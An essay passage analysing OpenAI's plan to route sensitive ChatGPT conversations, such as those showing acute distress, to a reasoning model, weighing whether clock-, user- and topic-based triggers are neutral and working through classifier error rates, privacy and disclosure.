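OpenAI planned to let the subject of a conversation determine which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

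By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which sounds much broader than acute distress. Switching happened message by message and was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

When an assistant uses a classifier to decide whether to switch a conversation to another model, the switch works as a content rule because it depends on what the conversation contains. It can look like friction because the user may notice only a slower answer. But unlike a 30-second wait, the switch may also change the advice the user gets, since another model writes the answer.

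Such a rule can affect a political argument without anyone intending it. Suppose a car has hit a child on the main street, and the child's mother asks ChatGPT to help her argue for closing the street. She writes about the accident, and the system sends her to the more cautious model. A shopkeeper who wants the street kept open writes about lost sales and keeps the model he chose. The two sides then get help from different models, and her answer may be better or worse than his.

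### Why distress is a good reason to look

The best defence of switching people in distress to a slower model is that they need a different response from someone who wants a recipe. A friend who heard talk of suicide would not ignore it just to treat every conversation alike. OpenAI could stay neutral by giving everyone the same model, but the slower one would make people wait longer for recipes, and the faster one would deprive people in crisis of whatever protection the slower model offers.

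An assistant also has less reason to ignore content than WhatsApp, which can't read its users' messages, because an assistant has to process every message to answer it. Unlike adding a moderator to a private chat, running the classifier therefore doesn't expose messages to a new reader, but it does produce a new judgement about the user, which the company might store or share.

How much the classifier's mistakes matter depends on what the system does after flagging a message. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million messages come from people in acute distress, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 900 messages correctly and 9,990 by mistake, or about 11 mistakes for every correct flag. That may be acceptable if a mistake means a slower answer for a novelist writing about grief, but it is much harder to accept if the system also alerts someone's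 parents, as OpenAI planned to do when it detected acute distress in a teenager with a linked account.

A company that relies on this defence should say which subjects trigger the switch and tell users when it happens, without waiting for them to ask. It should also publish how often the classifier is wrong, including in languages other than English. California requires operators to publish their procedures for suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. But a count of referrals does not show how many were mistakes or how many people the software missed.

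### Clock, user and topic

The three main triggers differ on each sense of neutrality.

| Trigger | Neutral rule? | Neutral purpose? | Neutral effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Yes | Yes if the aim is rest, less clearly if it is to discourage attachment | No: hardest on people in a hurry and perhaps on lonely people |
| User, such as a minor | Yes, unless the company guesses age from what people write | Yes if the aim is to protect children whatever they discuss | No: the burden falls on one group by design |
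| Topic, such as distress | No | Possibly, if the aim is to help people whatever their opinions | No: it falls on people who raise the topic and those the classifier misreads |

A rule based on conversation length can have a less neutral purpose than one based on topic. A company that interrupts every long conversation because it disapproves of friendship with machines is acting on a view about how people should live, even if it never reads the conversations. A company that scans every conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts can do so without approving or disapproving of anything the user says.

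A company can extend a topic rule beyond its original purpose in a way it can't with a three-hour timer. Once it has software that recognises distress, it can add other "sensitive" subjects, such as abortion or immigration, without changing anything the user sees.
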